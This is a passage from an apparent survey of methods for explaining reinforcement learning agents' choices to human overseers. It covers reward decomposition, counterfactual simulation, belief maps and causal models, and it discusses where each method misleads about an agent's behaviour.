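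The bars showed why. The agent's estimate for going up consisted of the reward for the treasure. Its estimate for each of the other three moves consisted of almost as much reward for the treasure, plus a reward for gold lying among the cliffs. The treasure component was calculated as if the agent would fetch the treasure next, and the gold component as if it would go for the gold, but the agent never did either.

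An explanation can accurately describe why an agent made a choice and still be wrong about what will follow. The agent compared the totals in these bars, and the imagined gold determined its choice, but an overseer who took the bars as a forecast would have wrongly expected the agent to collect gold.

The second environment was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The agent gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also gets small penalties for using fuel, and shaping rewards for things like slowing down and approaching the pad. The drQ agent landed reliably. Close to the ground, it fired its main engine instead of doing nothing, mainly because of the shaping rewards for velocity and distance. The crash component hardly mattered, although the researchers thought it should matter most there. Other decisions followed the same pattern. MacGlashan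 and colleagues found much the same in ten trials with a different measure, the *influence* of a component, which estimates how much the agent's action would change without it.

This matters because an agent that relies on shaping rewards may fail where those rewards are misleading. But a small crash bar doesn't prove that the agent gives little weight to crashing. The foil lasts for only one step, so two actions can carry almost the same risk of a crash even if the agent gives crashing a lot of weight.

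The HRA agent in Lunar Lander favored crashing because ending early avoided later penalties for fuel and speed. Its bars also showed large positive estimates for some penalties, including the one for high velocity, though a penalty can never add to the score. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this fault to Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Early in training, Adam's adaptive step sizes pushed some estimates slightly above zero, and the error could grow because later updates build on earlier estimates. The researchers doubt that anyone would have noticed the fault from the total alone.

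An agent can behave well even when one of its reward estimates is impossible. MacGlashan and colleagues saw crash estimates drift above zero in agents that had learned to land. Forcing the estimates to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't affect how well the agents learned.

They also compared each component's estimate with the reward the agent later collected. The landing estimates were wrong at the end of an episode, because the simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. Adding a timer to the observations largely fixed the problem. Anyone with a simulator can make this comparison, and it would have exposed the mistaken estimate of gold in Cliffworld, since the agent never collected any. To check the estimates for a foil, the overseer has to force the agent to take that action and then let it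 continue.

### The bars in later user studies

Two teams that later tested reward bars on people built their motorway agents on HRA. HRA's learning rule and its network are separate choices, so it matters whether the teams used the learning rule or only the network. RD², a method from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), has a similar network but chooses the next action by the total, as drQ does.

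In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report updating each head individually, so they used HRA's rule as well as its network. Amitai and colleagues describe HRA as a network with several heads, which fits either rule. The two papers share authors and a training algorithm, so Amitai and colleagues probably used HRA's rule too.

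Septon and colleagues write that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making policy, which is correct in the sense that the agent adds up these numbers and takes the action with the highest total. But under HRA's rule, the speed bar shows how much speed reward the car could collect if it maximized only that reward from the next step on. They also checked that an HRA agent earned about as much reward as an ordinary one. This suggests that the rule did not make the driving worse, but it does not test whether the bars were accurate.

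Participants in both studies had to rank an agent's priorities. They may well be able to do this correctly even from bars that are poor forecasts, because doubling the weight on lane changes doubles the target for that head. The studies are therefore reasonable evidence about how well people recognise priorities from reward bars, but much weaker evidence that the bars help people foresee what an agent will do.

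The bars show even less about danger. In both studies the agents lost points for crashing, but crashes had no component of their own, only lane changes, speed and the right-hand lane did. A crash ends the drive and all future reward, so a dangerous action may shrink all three bars, but a viewer can't tell that danger is the reason. Septon and colleagues trained Pac-Man agents with a component for dying, but participants saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they had no foil to compare it with.

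### Predicting events instead of rewards

Some rewards give a tool little to work with. A game that pays only for winning has a single component. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, replace the reward components with features that a person chooses, such as a spacecraft's tilt or its use of fuel. For each action, one part of the network predicts the discounted total of every feature if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy. A second part, the combining function C, turns these predictions into a Q-value:

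Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), …)

The agent computes its Q-values only from the predictions, so its choice must depend on them. A forecast that a tool made afterwards would lack this guarantee.

If C is a weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the fact and the foil. Usually C is a neural network, in which the importance of one feature depends on the others. Lin and colleagues handle this with *integrated gradients*. They move in a straight line from the foil's predictions to the fact's and average C's sensitivity to each feature along the way. This average, θᵢ, serves as the weight, and the contributions then add up exactly:

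Q(s, fact) − Q(s, foil) = Σ θᵢ [Fᵢ(s, fact) − Fᵢ(s, foil)]

They then use these contributions to compute a minimal sufficient explanation, much as before. The contributions add up exactly to the total, but this is not the only correct way to divide the credit. If an action is dangerous only when the speed is high and the gap is short, how much credit speed and gap each get depends on the path between the two sets of predictions, and using a straight line is a convention.

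Choosing readable features does not have to make the agent worse. Over ten training runs, these agents did as well as ordinary ones in CartPole and Lunar Lander. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II, the version with 17 features won almost every game. When checked against simulations, the predictions were fairly accurate by the end of training. Lin and colleagues also prove that a table-based version converges if the features are rich enough to determine the Q-values and the agent updates the targets it learns from at long enough intervals.

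Two of Lin and colleagues' examples expose flaws. In CartPole, the cart was close to the right end of its track and still moving right. The agent pushed left, and the explanation cited the cart's position. The researchers then flipped the situation, so the cart was about to run off the left end. The agent pushed left again, but this time the explanation cited the angle of the pole. The agent had not learned that the left boundary mattered.

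In Tug of War, the agent faced a large attack on its bottom base with plenty of money to defend it, but bought almost nothing and lost. The explanation showed that the agent predicted a better defence from spending the money, but the damage it expected to do later in the top half of the map outweighed this. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training.

Both agents were incompetent rather than misaligned, and the remedy for both was more varied training. Their behaviour alone showed that something was wrong, and the bars helped to identify the problem. But the researchers picked these situations themselves and knew the games well. They left testing whether other people could find flaws this way to future work.

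### A harm without a bar

Reward bars can expose bad weights on the reward components that designers thought to include. MacGlashan and colleagues studied a simulated two-legged robot that tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling over dominated its decisions at that stage and seemed to discourage it from trying to walk. When they started the penalty at a hundredth of its full weight and raised it gradually, the robot made significantly more progress.

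The motorway agent that cuts in has a different fault, which is that its reward has no component for the driver behind. If the 0.1 advantage of cutting in over waiting comes entirely from speed, the chart has one small positive bar and no negative ones, so it gives no sign that the overseer would put the difference at −5.9.

Even when a harm has a component, the explanation can omit it if the designers group it with something else. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many ways to split a reward. In the lane-change example, if the designers had merged speed and collisions into a single component called "progress", its bar would be +1. Lane position, at +3, would then be enough to outweigh traffic rules, at −2, and the minimal explanation would be "lane position, despite traffic rules". The agent, its choice and the total would be unchanged, but the answer would no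 longer mention collisions.

Even well-chosen reward components don't show which parts of the state they depend on, an objection that Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. A collision bar of −6, for example, could be due to the car behind or to a lorry ahead. The researchers train a filter for each component that lets through only the information needed to predict that reward. They tested the agents' learning only with rewards that the environment had already split, so their method also depends on somebody having named the components.

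An overseer who suspects a particular harm can, in principle, add a component for it to the breakdown. In MacGlashan and colleagues' version, each component has a weight that doesn't affect what its Q-value measures. A component that counts hard braking by other drivers could therefore have a weight of zero, so that it would not change the agent's choices but would still show how much more hard braking follows from cutting in. HRA's rule would not work here because it would estimate the hard braking caused by a car that tried only to avoid causing it.

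Embedded self-predictions could include hard braking as a feature from the start, but the overseer would have to look at the chart of raw predictions to notice a difference between the actions. If the reward ignores hard braking, the combining function will probably learn to give it almost no weight. Its contribution to the choice will then be close to zero, and the minimal explanation will leave it out. If the overseer had thought to include the feature, the raw predictions would still show the difference, perhaps 0.8 more cases of hard braking after cutting in than after waiting.

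## Answering by showing where the alternative would have led

An overseer who asks why the car didn't brake may want to see what would have happened if it had. A chart of expected rewards can't show that, even if it includes a bar for the relevant harm. Several methods therefore predict what would have followed from the foil, the alternative the overseer asked about. Each method needs a rule for how long the agent must keep to the foil and a way to predict the rest of what happens.

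### Turning a question into a policy

A tool has to turn a foil such as "brake and stay behind" into a policy before it can follow it. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa and colleagues do this by adding a bonus to the agent's own Q-values:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

B is a bonus for the actions in the user's question. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, rather than right until it hits a wall and then up. The bonus makes "right" score higher than the agent's preferred action until the agent reaches the wall, and then does the same for "up".

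The tool learns B by simulation, using an extra reward meant to be just large enough for the foil to win. The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order for this, and would penalise a foil that earns less. The extra reward is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the state the question is about, so it falls to 37 per cent at a distance of σ and about 0.01 per cent at 3σ. σ therefore sets roughly how long the car stays behind the slow vehicle before it drives normally again. Even during the foil, the agent may do something else if that is worth much more. The result is what this agent would do if it were also rewarded for braking, which may differ from what a careful driver would do.

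The tool then simulates both policies from the same state, taking the most probable next state at each step. Classifiers label each step with terms a person can understand, such as "next to a trap", and with outcomes marked as good or bad. The tool then removes what the two futures share and puts the rest into a sentence template. For the motorway agent, the answer might read: "For the next 20 actions I will mostly hold my speed. This gets me past the van but makes another car brake hard."

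Hard braking can appear in this answer even if the reward ignores it, as long as someone has trained a classifier to detect it. But the comparison treats each future as a set of events, so the answer can omit an event that happens once in one future and ten times in the other. Following only the most probable path also hides rare events. If cutting in causes a crash one time in twenty and braking causes a crash one time in a thousand, neither simulated future will include one.

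Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people to find out what they wanted from such explanations. Participants saw pairs of examples for the grid task, chose the one that helped them more to understand the agent, and then said what had guided their choices. They preferred explanations of strategy to explanations of single actions, and ample information to little. The researchers point out that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey also didn't ask participants to use the explanations, so it can't show which kind they understood better. Preference can be a poor guide to understanding. In a later study of COViz, about half the participants ranked last the combination of explanations that had helped them most.

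### One forced step, or several

COViz uses a much simpler foil. At each step of a simulated drive, the tool saves the simulator's state, forces the agent to take its second-best action once, and lets it follow its own policy for k steps. It then restores the saved state and continues with the action the agent chose. In the video, a red rectangle marks the alternative car as its path diverges from the real one's. Amitai and colleagues ran 200 drives for each agent. With k = 7, an 80-step drive needs 560 extra simulation steps, but the tool can run them in advance.

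One forced step often changes little, because an agent whose policy favours the left lane can still move there a second later. Seven seconds on, the two cars may be only a few metres apart. An overseer could conclude that braking makes no difference, although the video shows only that one second of braking makes little difference. The effect of one forced step depends on the task, since an agent forced off a cliff can't steer back. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

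*TalkToAgent* allows this. In its test system, an agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and a user can ask what would happen if one pump stayed at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. That covers ten decisions, after which the agent takes over again. For a request such as "more conservative", the tool smooths the agent's actions:

new action = last new action + α × (agent's action − last new action)

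An α below 1 makes the control more conservative, and an α above 1 makes it more aggressive. If the agent would raise the voltage from 2 to 3 in one step, α = 0.3 raises it to 2.3 and then 2.51.

The agent sometimes let a tank's water level move away from its target before correcting it, which looks like a mistake. When the tool simulated the opposite behaviour, that level improved immediately, but the level in another tank moved further from its target and overall control got worse. Seeing this would have given an operator who was about to override the agent a good reason not to.

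A language model can also choose which alternatives to try. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a language model queries a driving simulator about what would happen if a vehicle carried out a whole manoeuvre, or if it weren't there at all. In one scenario, a car had moved into the left lane. The simulations showed that if it had stayed in its lane, it would have had to slow down sharply for a vehicle merging in front. If that vehicle hadn't merged, the car would have stayed in its lane. The first result gives the outcome of the foil, staying in lane, and the second gives a situation in which the car would have chosen it.

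Over ten scenarios, all five language models' explanations scored higher for correctness with the simulator than without it. But another language model did the scoring, and the reported explanations were the best-scoring from up to ten rounds, which may account for part of the gain. With three models, the simulator-based explanations also made the scoring model less accurate at predicting a vehicle's next action.

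### Which actions would have prevented a crash

After a crash, the overseer may have no particular foil in mind and just want to know what would have prevented it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for a changed version of the agent's last k actions that avoids the failure, and evaluates each candidate by five criteria. In the invented example below, k = 5 and the only change is that the agent slows down three steps before the crash.

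| Criterion | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the new sequence avoids the crash when everything outside the agent's control happens as before | Yes |
| Proximity | How much the actions differ on average; for a fixed list of actions, the share that changed | 0.2 |
| Sparsity | How many actions changed | 1 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | How likely the new sequence is to avoid the crash when other traffic behaves differently | 0.85 |
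| Recency | How far back the changes are, adding 2i/(k(k + 1)) for a change i steps before the crash | 0.2 |

Lower scores are better for proximity, sparsity and recency, but higher scores are better for stochastic uncertainty, despite its name. The printed formula for recency leaves out the factor i, but the reported scores make sense only with it. On the motorway, where the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, proximity and sparsity measure the same thing.

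ACTER requires validity and tries to improve the other four scores together. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, which starts with 50 slightly altered copies of the failed sequence, then combines and mutates the better ones over five generations. No single sequence may be best on every score, so ACTER keeps several that make different trade-offs. For example, one might change a single late action and usually avoid the failure, while another changes two earlier actions and almost always avoids it.

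The motorway agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives. ACTER found a way to avoid the crash in 89 per cent of these cases, compared with 53 per cent for the best baseline, which changed an action when the agent was uncertain. Some of this advantage probably comes from ACTER being allowed to make more changes, since it changed about 1.5 of the five actions on average and the baselines could change only one. Its solutions were also more robust, scoring 0.85 for stochastic uncertainty against 0.76 for the best baseline.

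It isn't clear why ACTER failed in the other 11 per cent. The crash may already have been unavoidable five steps earlier, or the search may have missed a solution. With five actions and five steps, there are only 3,125 possible sequences, so trying them all would settle the question.

ACTER shows what the agent should have done, but not why it did something else. An agent that misjudged the gap could crash in the same way as one that accepted the risk, and both could get the same correction. In a user study, the sequences also made participants more confident but no better at correcting crashes. Still, the overseer can decide that forcing another driver to brake hard counts as a failure. Gajcin and Dusparic's search can then look for a better way to handle a cut-in that the agent's reward does not penalize.

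### Luck and the simulator

These methods need a simulator or a *world model*, a model trained to predict what happens next. Even a perfect simulator can mislead if it draws new random events for the foil. Suppose the driver behind looks away one time in twenty. They were paying attention during the real drive, but in the simulated one they look away and hit the braking car. The overseer would blame the braking for what was mostly bad luck. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for agents that learn by imagining alternatives, and reduces it by reusing the randomness of the observed events.

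A counterfactual should replay the same episode and change only the decision, a requirement that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the same-world constraint. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers. ACTER's validity test also holds random events fixed, while its test of stochastic uncertainty varies them. From the two tests, the overseer can learn whether slowing down would have prevented this crash and how often it would prevent similar ones.

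Nobody can replay a real road. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what happened can't, on its own, work out what would have happened under the same hidden disturbance, however much data it has. It can come close with a correction, if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces:

foil's outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for foil − prediction for fact)

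Suppose a model predicts that a boat will move 3 metres, but a current carries it 4. If the model predicts 0.5 metres for the alternative action (the foil), the corrected estimate adds the difference between the two predictions to the observed distance, giving 4 + (0.5 − 3) = 1.5 metres. On four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. It can fail where outcomes change abruptly, as in a collision, so it may be least reliable in the cases that matter most to an overseer.

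World models also get less accurate the further ahead they predict, because each prediction builds on the errors of the last. A simulator's weak point is how it models the other drivers. If they always react in time, braking will look safer than it is.

### Predicting events without a simulator

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns to predict what will happen at each future step directly, without step-by-step simulation. For an event such as running out of fuel, the method estimates the probability that it will happen h steps after an action if the agent follows its policy from then on. It learns one value that counts events over the first h steps and another that counts them over the first h − 1. The difference between them, adjusted for discounting, is the probability of the event at step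 h. The training data includes actions the agent would normally reject, so the method can make predictions for the foil too.

In Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi task, moving uses fuel and traffic sometimes delays the taxi. The chart showed that with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably collect its passenger after four or five steps and deliver them after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would refuel first, delaying the pickup until about step 18. An ordinary Q-value would not show this change of plan. They suggest that a designer who saw that the taxi still risked running out with 10 units could adjust the penalty to encourage refuelling.

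They also compared going south, the agent's choice, with going east to refuel first. Going south would probably deliver the passenger by step 7, but with a chance of about one half of running out of fuel at step 6. By the following step, the expected penalties for running out were similar on both routes, despite the refuelling. South was better overall because the eastern route was longer and needed a stop for fuel.

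Ruggeri and colleagues checked their predictions against exact calculations and concluded that the predictions were reliable. The average errors were tiny, but the largest errors matter more to an overseer, who asks about one action in one state. Averaged over ten training runs, the largest error in the predicted chance of running out of fuel was about 34 percentage points for actions the agent had not chosen and about 17 for actions it had. The errors were mostly underestimates, so a dangerous action could look safer than it was.

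### What the agent expected

An outcome can explain the agent's choice only if it matches what the agent expected. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that Q-values alone are not enough to recover those expectations. In their proof, an agent can take an upper or a lower path, and the best total reward on either is 2. The value of the starting state is 2 whichever path the agent has settled on, so we can't tell from this value which path it expects to take.

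One counterexample shows that no method of this kind works in every task, but some may work in particular tasks. Somebody with a simulator can also still watch where the agent goes. The result also shows why a Q-value can hide a danger. In an invented example, a lane change with a Q-value of 5 might be certain to bring a reward of 5, or it might have a 95 per cent chance of a reward of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of a crash with a reward of −90, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 is also 5.

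Yau and colleagues therefore record the missing information during training, in a *belief map*. For each action in each state, the map H holds the number of times the agent expects to visit every state and take every action later on, with distant visits counting for less. Its update copies Q-learning's but counts a visit where Q-learning would add a reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

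The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x] R(x)

Here x ranges over all state-action pairs. If the agent stores both H and Q in tables that start at zero, this equation holds after every update, because both sides begin equal and each update changes them by the same amount. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action.

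Subtracting the foil's map from the fact's map gives a contrastive explanation. In a taxi task, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, which is the ambiguity described in the theorem. In another case, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

With deep networks, the guarantee no longer holds. The networks for H and Q start with different random weights, so the equation is false at first, and training makes it only approximately true. Yau and colleagues warn that a mistaken account of an agent's intentions could lead to harmful repairs. An overseer can detect some errors by checking whether the map gives the right Q-value, but a match wouldn't prove that the map was right, because many different maps add up to the same number.

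The size of the state space is another obstacle. The taxi task has 500 states, but the motorway agent's state consists of continuous positions and speeds. Somebody would have to group these into a manageable number of situations, and an overseer could see only the distinctions that the grouping kept.

Other agents require different methods for finding out what they expect. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) modify the agent's own value estimator to predict the next several rewards separately. Some agents plan with a world model, and running that model shows what they expect. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate alternative futures this way. By contrast, Ruggeri and colleagues trained their predictors after the agent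 had finished learning, so their charts estimate what the policy will lead to rather than what the agent expected.

### Comparing expectations with outcomes

Yau and colleagues' blackjack example shows why an overseer might want both a belief map and forward simulation. They trained an agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card. Forward simulation alone would show the real risk, but not the agent's mistaken estimate of it.

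The same comparison could help when the motorway agent cuts in front of another car, if the overseer has a reliable belief map and a reliable simulator.

| Did the agent expect a high risk of a crash? | Does the simulator show one? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The agent misjudges the situation, perhaps because it met too few like it in training |
| Yes | Yes | The reward makes the risk worth taking |
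| Yes | No | The agent misjudges the situation, and the reward also makes risky driving worthwhile |
| No | No | No sign of a fault to do with crashes |

The first fault calls for different training experience and the second for a different reward.

In the last row, the agent may still be forcing other drivers to brake hard. A belief map can reveal this even if the reward leaves it out, because the map counts expected visits to every state, regardless of reward. This works only if the states record whether a car is braking hard and the overseer knows to look for it. If the map shows that the agent expected the hard braking and cut in anyway, the overseer has good evidence that the reward is at fault.

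## Answering with a causal model of the task

A simulation can show that braking would have delayed the car by ten seconds, but not the steps by which braking would have caused the delay. A causal model lets a tool include such steps in its answer, for example that moving left clears the road ahead, which lets the car go faster and earn more reward.

### Arrows that carry actions

A *structural causal model* describes a situation with variables and equations. Some variables, such as the weather, come from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that calculates its value from the variables that directly affect it. In a diagram of the model, an arrow marks each direct influence. For instance, in a model of a robot that delivers coffee, the user has coffee when the robot has coffee and is in the right place, so two arrows point to "user has coffee". To work out what would happen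 if something were different, one changes a variable and recalculates every variable that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) attached actions to the arrows of a causal graph. In their *action influence model*, a variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. They tested this model on an agent that played StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and an army, cut down to four actions and nine variables. Building a supply depot changes the number of depots, and building barracks changes the number of barracks. Both numbers affect the size of the army after the agent trains marines. The size of the army affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys when it attacks.

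A person draws the arrows in the causal graph, and the tool learns the equations while the agent trains. It records each action with the states before and after it, then fits a regression to these records. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for building depots. Madumal and colleagues argue that drawing the arrows is much easier than modelling the whole game, and that the equations need only be good enough for explaining.

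### Why a supply depot rather than barracks?

In their worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. It builds another depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The tool answers in five steps:

1. Follow the arrows from the chosen action to the reward: supply depots → army → enemy units and buildings destroyed.
2. Do the same for the foil: barracks → army → enemy units and buildings destroyed.
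3. Shorten each chain to the variable the action changes first, the variables just before the reward, and the reward. These chains are so short that nothing drops out.
4. Work out the values at which the agent should have chosen barracks. Here that is 3 depots, with everything else unchanged.
5. Keep what differs, which is 1 depot against 3, and add the goal.

Madumal and colleagues call the result a *minimally complete contrastive explanation*. Here, the explanation is that building a supply depot to have more depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

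The sentence is less informative than the calculation behind it. It omits the 1 and the 3, which are the only hint of when the agent would build barracks. It also includes the goal, which can't explain the choice because both chains end there. The researchers kept the goal because psychologists had found that people consider goals the most important part of explaining an action.

The paper also calls 3 the optimal number of depots without showing how to calculate it. By the paper's definition, the tool simulates what follows from building barracks, but the number of depots does not depend on barracks, so the simulation would leave it at 1.

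### Actions that make later actions possible

The same researchers then asked 30 people to explain the StarCraft agent's behaviour in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned something the agent would do later, for example that it wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident.

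An action influence model can show that building barracks leads to a larger army, but it doesn't identify the action that comes next. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a recurrent neural network that takes a sequence of past states and actions and predicts the later action that depends most on the present one. If a user asks why the agent trains marines rather than building barracks, the answer is that its army is below the optimal size of 18 and that training marines will enable an attack. On the motorway, a distal explanation might be that the car moved left so that it could overtake two vehicles later.

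The paper's second change matters more for oversight. The paper acknowledges that the fitted equations describe the environment and not the policy, so they show why an action was a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. The new method therefore trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent's choices and builds explanations from the tree's branches. For a why-not question, the tool adjusts the values at the branches until the tree's output is the foil. In one case the agent had three barracks, and the tree would have predicted building more only if the agent had had fewer than two.

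But the tool then removes any variable that is not on the causal chain from the action to the reward. This shortens the answer but can delete the evidence an overseer needs most. If an agent had learned to build depots whenever some irrelevant number was high, the tree could show this, but the filter would remove that number from the answer.

Ninety people tried these explanations in three scenarios. In one, they had to cooperate with the agent and say what they themselves would do next. They were right 81 per cent of the time with distal explanations and 50 per cent with the earlier causal ones. In the other two, they had to predict what the agent would do, and the differences between the two kinds of explanation were smaller and not significant. Naming the later action may therefore help people understand the task more than the agent.

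### Learning the arrows from data

According to Saulières, the shortcoming of this work is that the graph is drawn by hand. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from recorded steps. They test each pair of variables and draw an arrow from one to the other if the second's later value still depends on the first's present value once everything else about the present is known. In the model they learned without this test, supply depots multiply by themselves as time passes.

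Neural networks then learn the equations and weights that show how much each variable matters under a given action. To explain an action, the tool simulates several steps ahead, using the agent's own policy after the first step, and highlights every path that leads to a reward. It can do the same for the foil. In a test environment with a known structure, the method recovered 99.3 per cent of the dependencies.

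In a StarCraft task where the agent had to produce as many marines as possible, the graph showed two sensible reasons for building supply depots: barracks require one, and more depots allow more marines. However, it had no arrow from workers to money, although workers bring in money. Yu and colleagues think the agent tried building workers too rarely for the data to show the effect. The missing arrow is an error in the model of the game, but it is useful to an overseer because it reveals a gap in the agent's experience.

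A missing arrow can also mislead. In Lunar Lander, the method found nothing that influenced whether the spacecraft came to rest, and Yu and colleagues concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the policy. The data show only that the policy gave few opportunities to learn what causes the spacecraft to come to rest, which could also be true of an agent that was trying to do so.

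In the StarCraft task, the agent learned partly from experience simulated by the causal model. Yu and colleagues argue that using one model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful. The model is more closely connected to the agent than a graph that somebody draws after training, but the policy is a separate network that doesn't use the graph to choose actions.

### Finding the variables

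Yu and colleagues' method requires an environment already divided into variables. StarCraft's interface provides hundreds, which the researchers reduced to six by hand. Work since 2025 has loosened this requirement, though each method has its own limits.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, a tool that detects the objects on the screen of an Atari game, searches for simple equations that link their positions to the emulator's memory, and works out how each memory value changes. A language model then labels the values, for example as the ball's vertical speed. COMET needs access to the simulator's memory, so it can't work from a camera on a real road. In Pong, it also mistook the ball's speed for the speed of the opponent's paddle, because the opponent follows the ball and the simpler equation nearly always fits.

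Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, find variables by comparing what happens after each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. If one switch on a lamp changes only the brightness and another only the colour, brightness and colour are separate variables. The method worked from pixels alone in three small grid worlds, but it did not isolate the position of a door that the agent had to open but could not move. It might also miss another driver's braking, because the agent influences that only indirectly and after a delay. The variables have no names, so someone has to work out what each one means. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues built the method to help agents learn, and nobody has yet shown that it produces good explanations.

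A causal model that uses learned variables can perform worse than a model with no causal structure. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested models that screened out unsafe actions in small artificial systems. He scored their excess safety violations from 0, for a planner that knew the true equations, to 1, for one that assumed its actions had no effect. With the real variables, the causal model scored 0.25 and recovered every graph of ten variables exactly. With learned variables, it scored 0.68 and got about eight arrows wrong in graphs with 8 to 15 arrows. The best model without causal structure scored 0.31. The training did not force the learned variables to match the ones that the actions changed.

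In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) still ask experts to name the variables, because people have to do a lot of grouping and pruning of automatically discovered concepts. Their method learns the causal arrows between the variables and no longer ties them to actions. They argue that action influence models explain little about games with many units, where viewers can already see what an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" represents.

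On a motorway, the set of variables changes as cars come and go. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) propose a model that builds a new graph for each possible action over whatever objects are present, but they have not reported any results. They prove that recorded data can't determine how often switching actions would do harm. Suppose cutting in and braking each lead to a crash one time in a hundred. The records would look the same whether braking prevented all the crashes that cutting in causes and created as many new ones, or the same crashes happened whichever action was taken.

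### The game's causes and the agent's reasons

If an agent that chose its StarCraft actions at random happened to build a depot in the worked example, the action influence model would give the same answer as before, including the goal. The tool uses the graph, the equations, the state and the two actions, but not the policy. An explanation based on a hand-drawn graph can therefore give a sensible reason for an action the agent chose at random.

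Agents can also act for reasons that the graph doesn't contain. In Pong, agents learn to position themselves by watching the opponent's paddle, because the opponent keeps level with the ball. Dillies and colleagues show an agent that earns the maximum score this way but moves down and misses the ball when they hide the opponent. An explanation based on a correct causal model of Pong would be that the agent moved to return the ball, so an overseer would have no reason to expect that failure.

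A graph of the task also shows what an action does, which may differ from what the agent is pursuing. When the motorway agent cuts in, the driver behind brakes hard, and an overseer could add that to the graph. But an action influence model defines rewards as the variables with no outgoing arrows, so if nothing in the graph followed from the hard braking, the tool would report it as one of the agent's goals. In Yu and colleagues' version, the user lists the rewards separately, so the answer would include the braking only if the user listed it as a reward. The chain would then correctly show that moving left leads to hard braking, but not whether the agent sought this, ignored it or failed to foresee it.

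### Testing the equations against the agent

Madumal and colleagues can reply that their equations can be tested by using them to predict the agent's next action. For each action, the tool calculates how much the affected variable would change, and it predicts that the agent will choose the action with the largest change. If the die-rolling agent had four actions, the tool would be right only a quarter of the time. Its predictions for trained agents were mostly much more accurate, and those of the decision trees from the later paper were more accurate still.

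| Task | Correct with causal equations | Correct with small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 91–95% | 97% |
| CartPole | 82–86% | 97% |
| MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) | 58–70% | 89% |
| Taxi | 68–74% | 82% |
| Lunar Lander | 64–72% | 73% |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 56–57% | 68% |

The ranges cover three types of regression. BipedalWalker has continuous actions, which the causal model can't handle accurately. The StarCraft result is good evidence that the model captures regularities in that agent's play. In a study of 120 people, the explanations also helped participants predict the agent's actions. But the table has no simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action. The prediction rule also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy and so takes the action with the most impact, which an overseer looking for a flawed agent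 can't assume.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to modelling the agent. In their prediction tests, the agent's action is itself a variable, with arrows from the features that influence it. Their models predicted 86 to 91 per cent of actions in four tasks and beat an ordinary decision tree in three. These scores exclude states in which the graph showed no cause for the action. The researchers say the graphs approximate the policy's behaviour but do not recover its internal reasoning.

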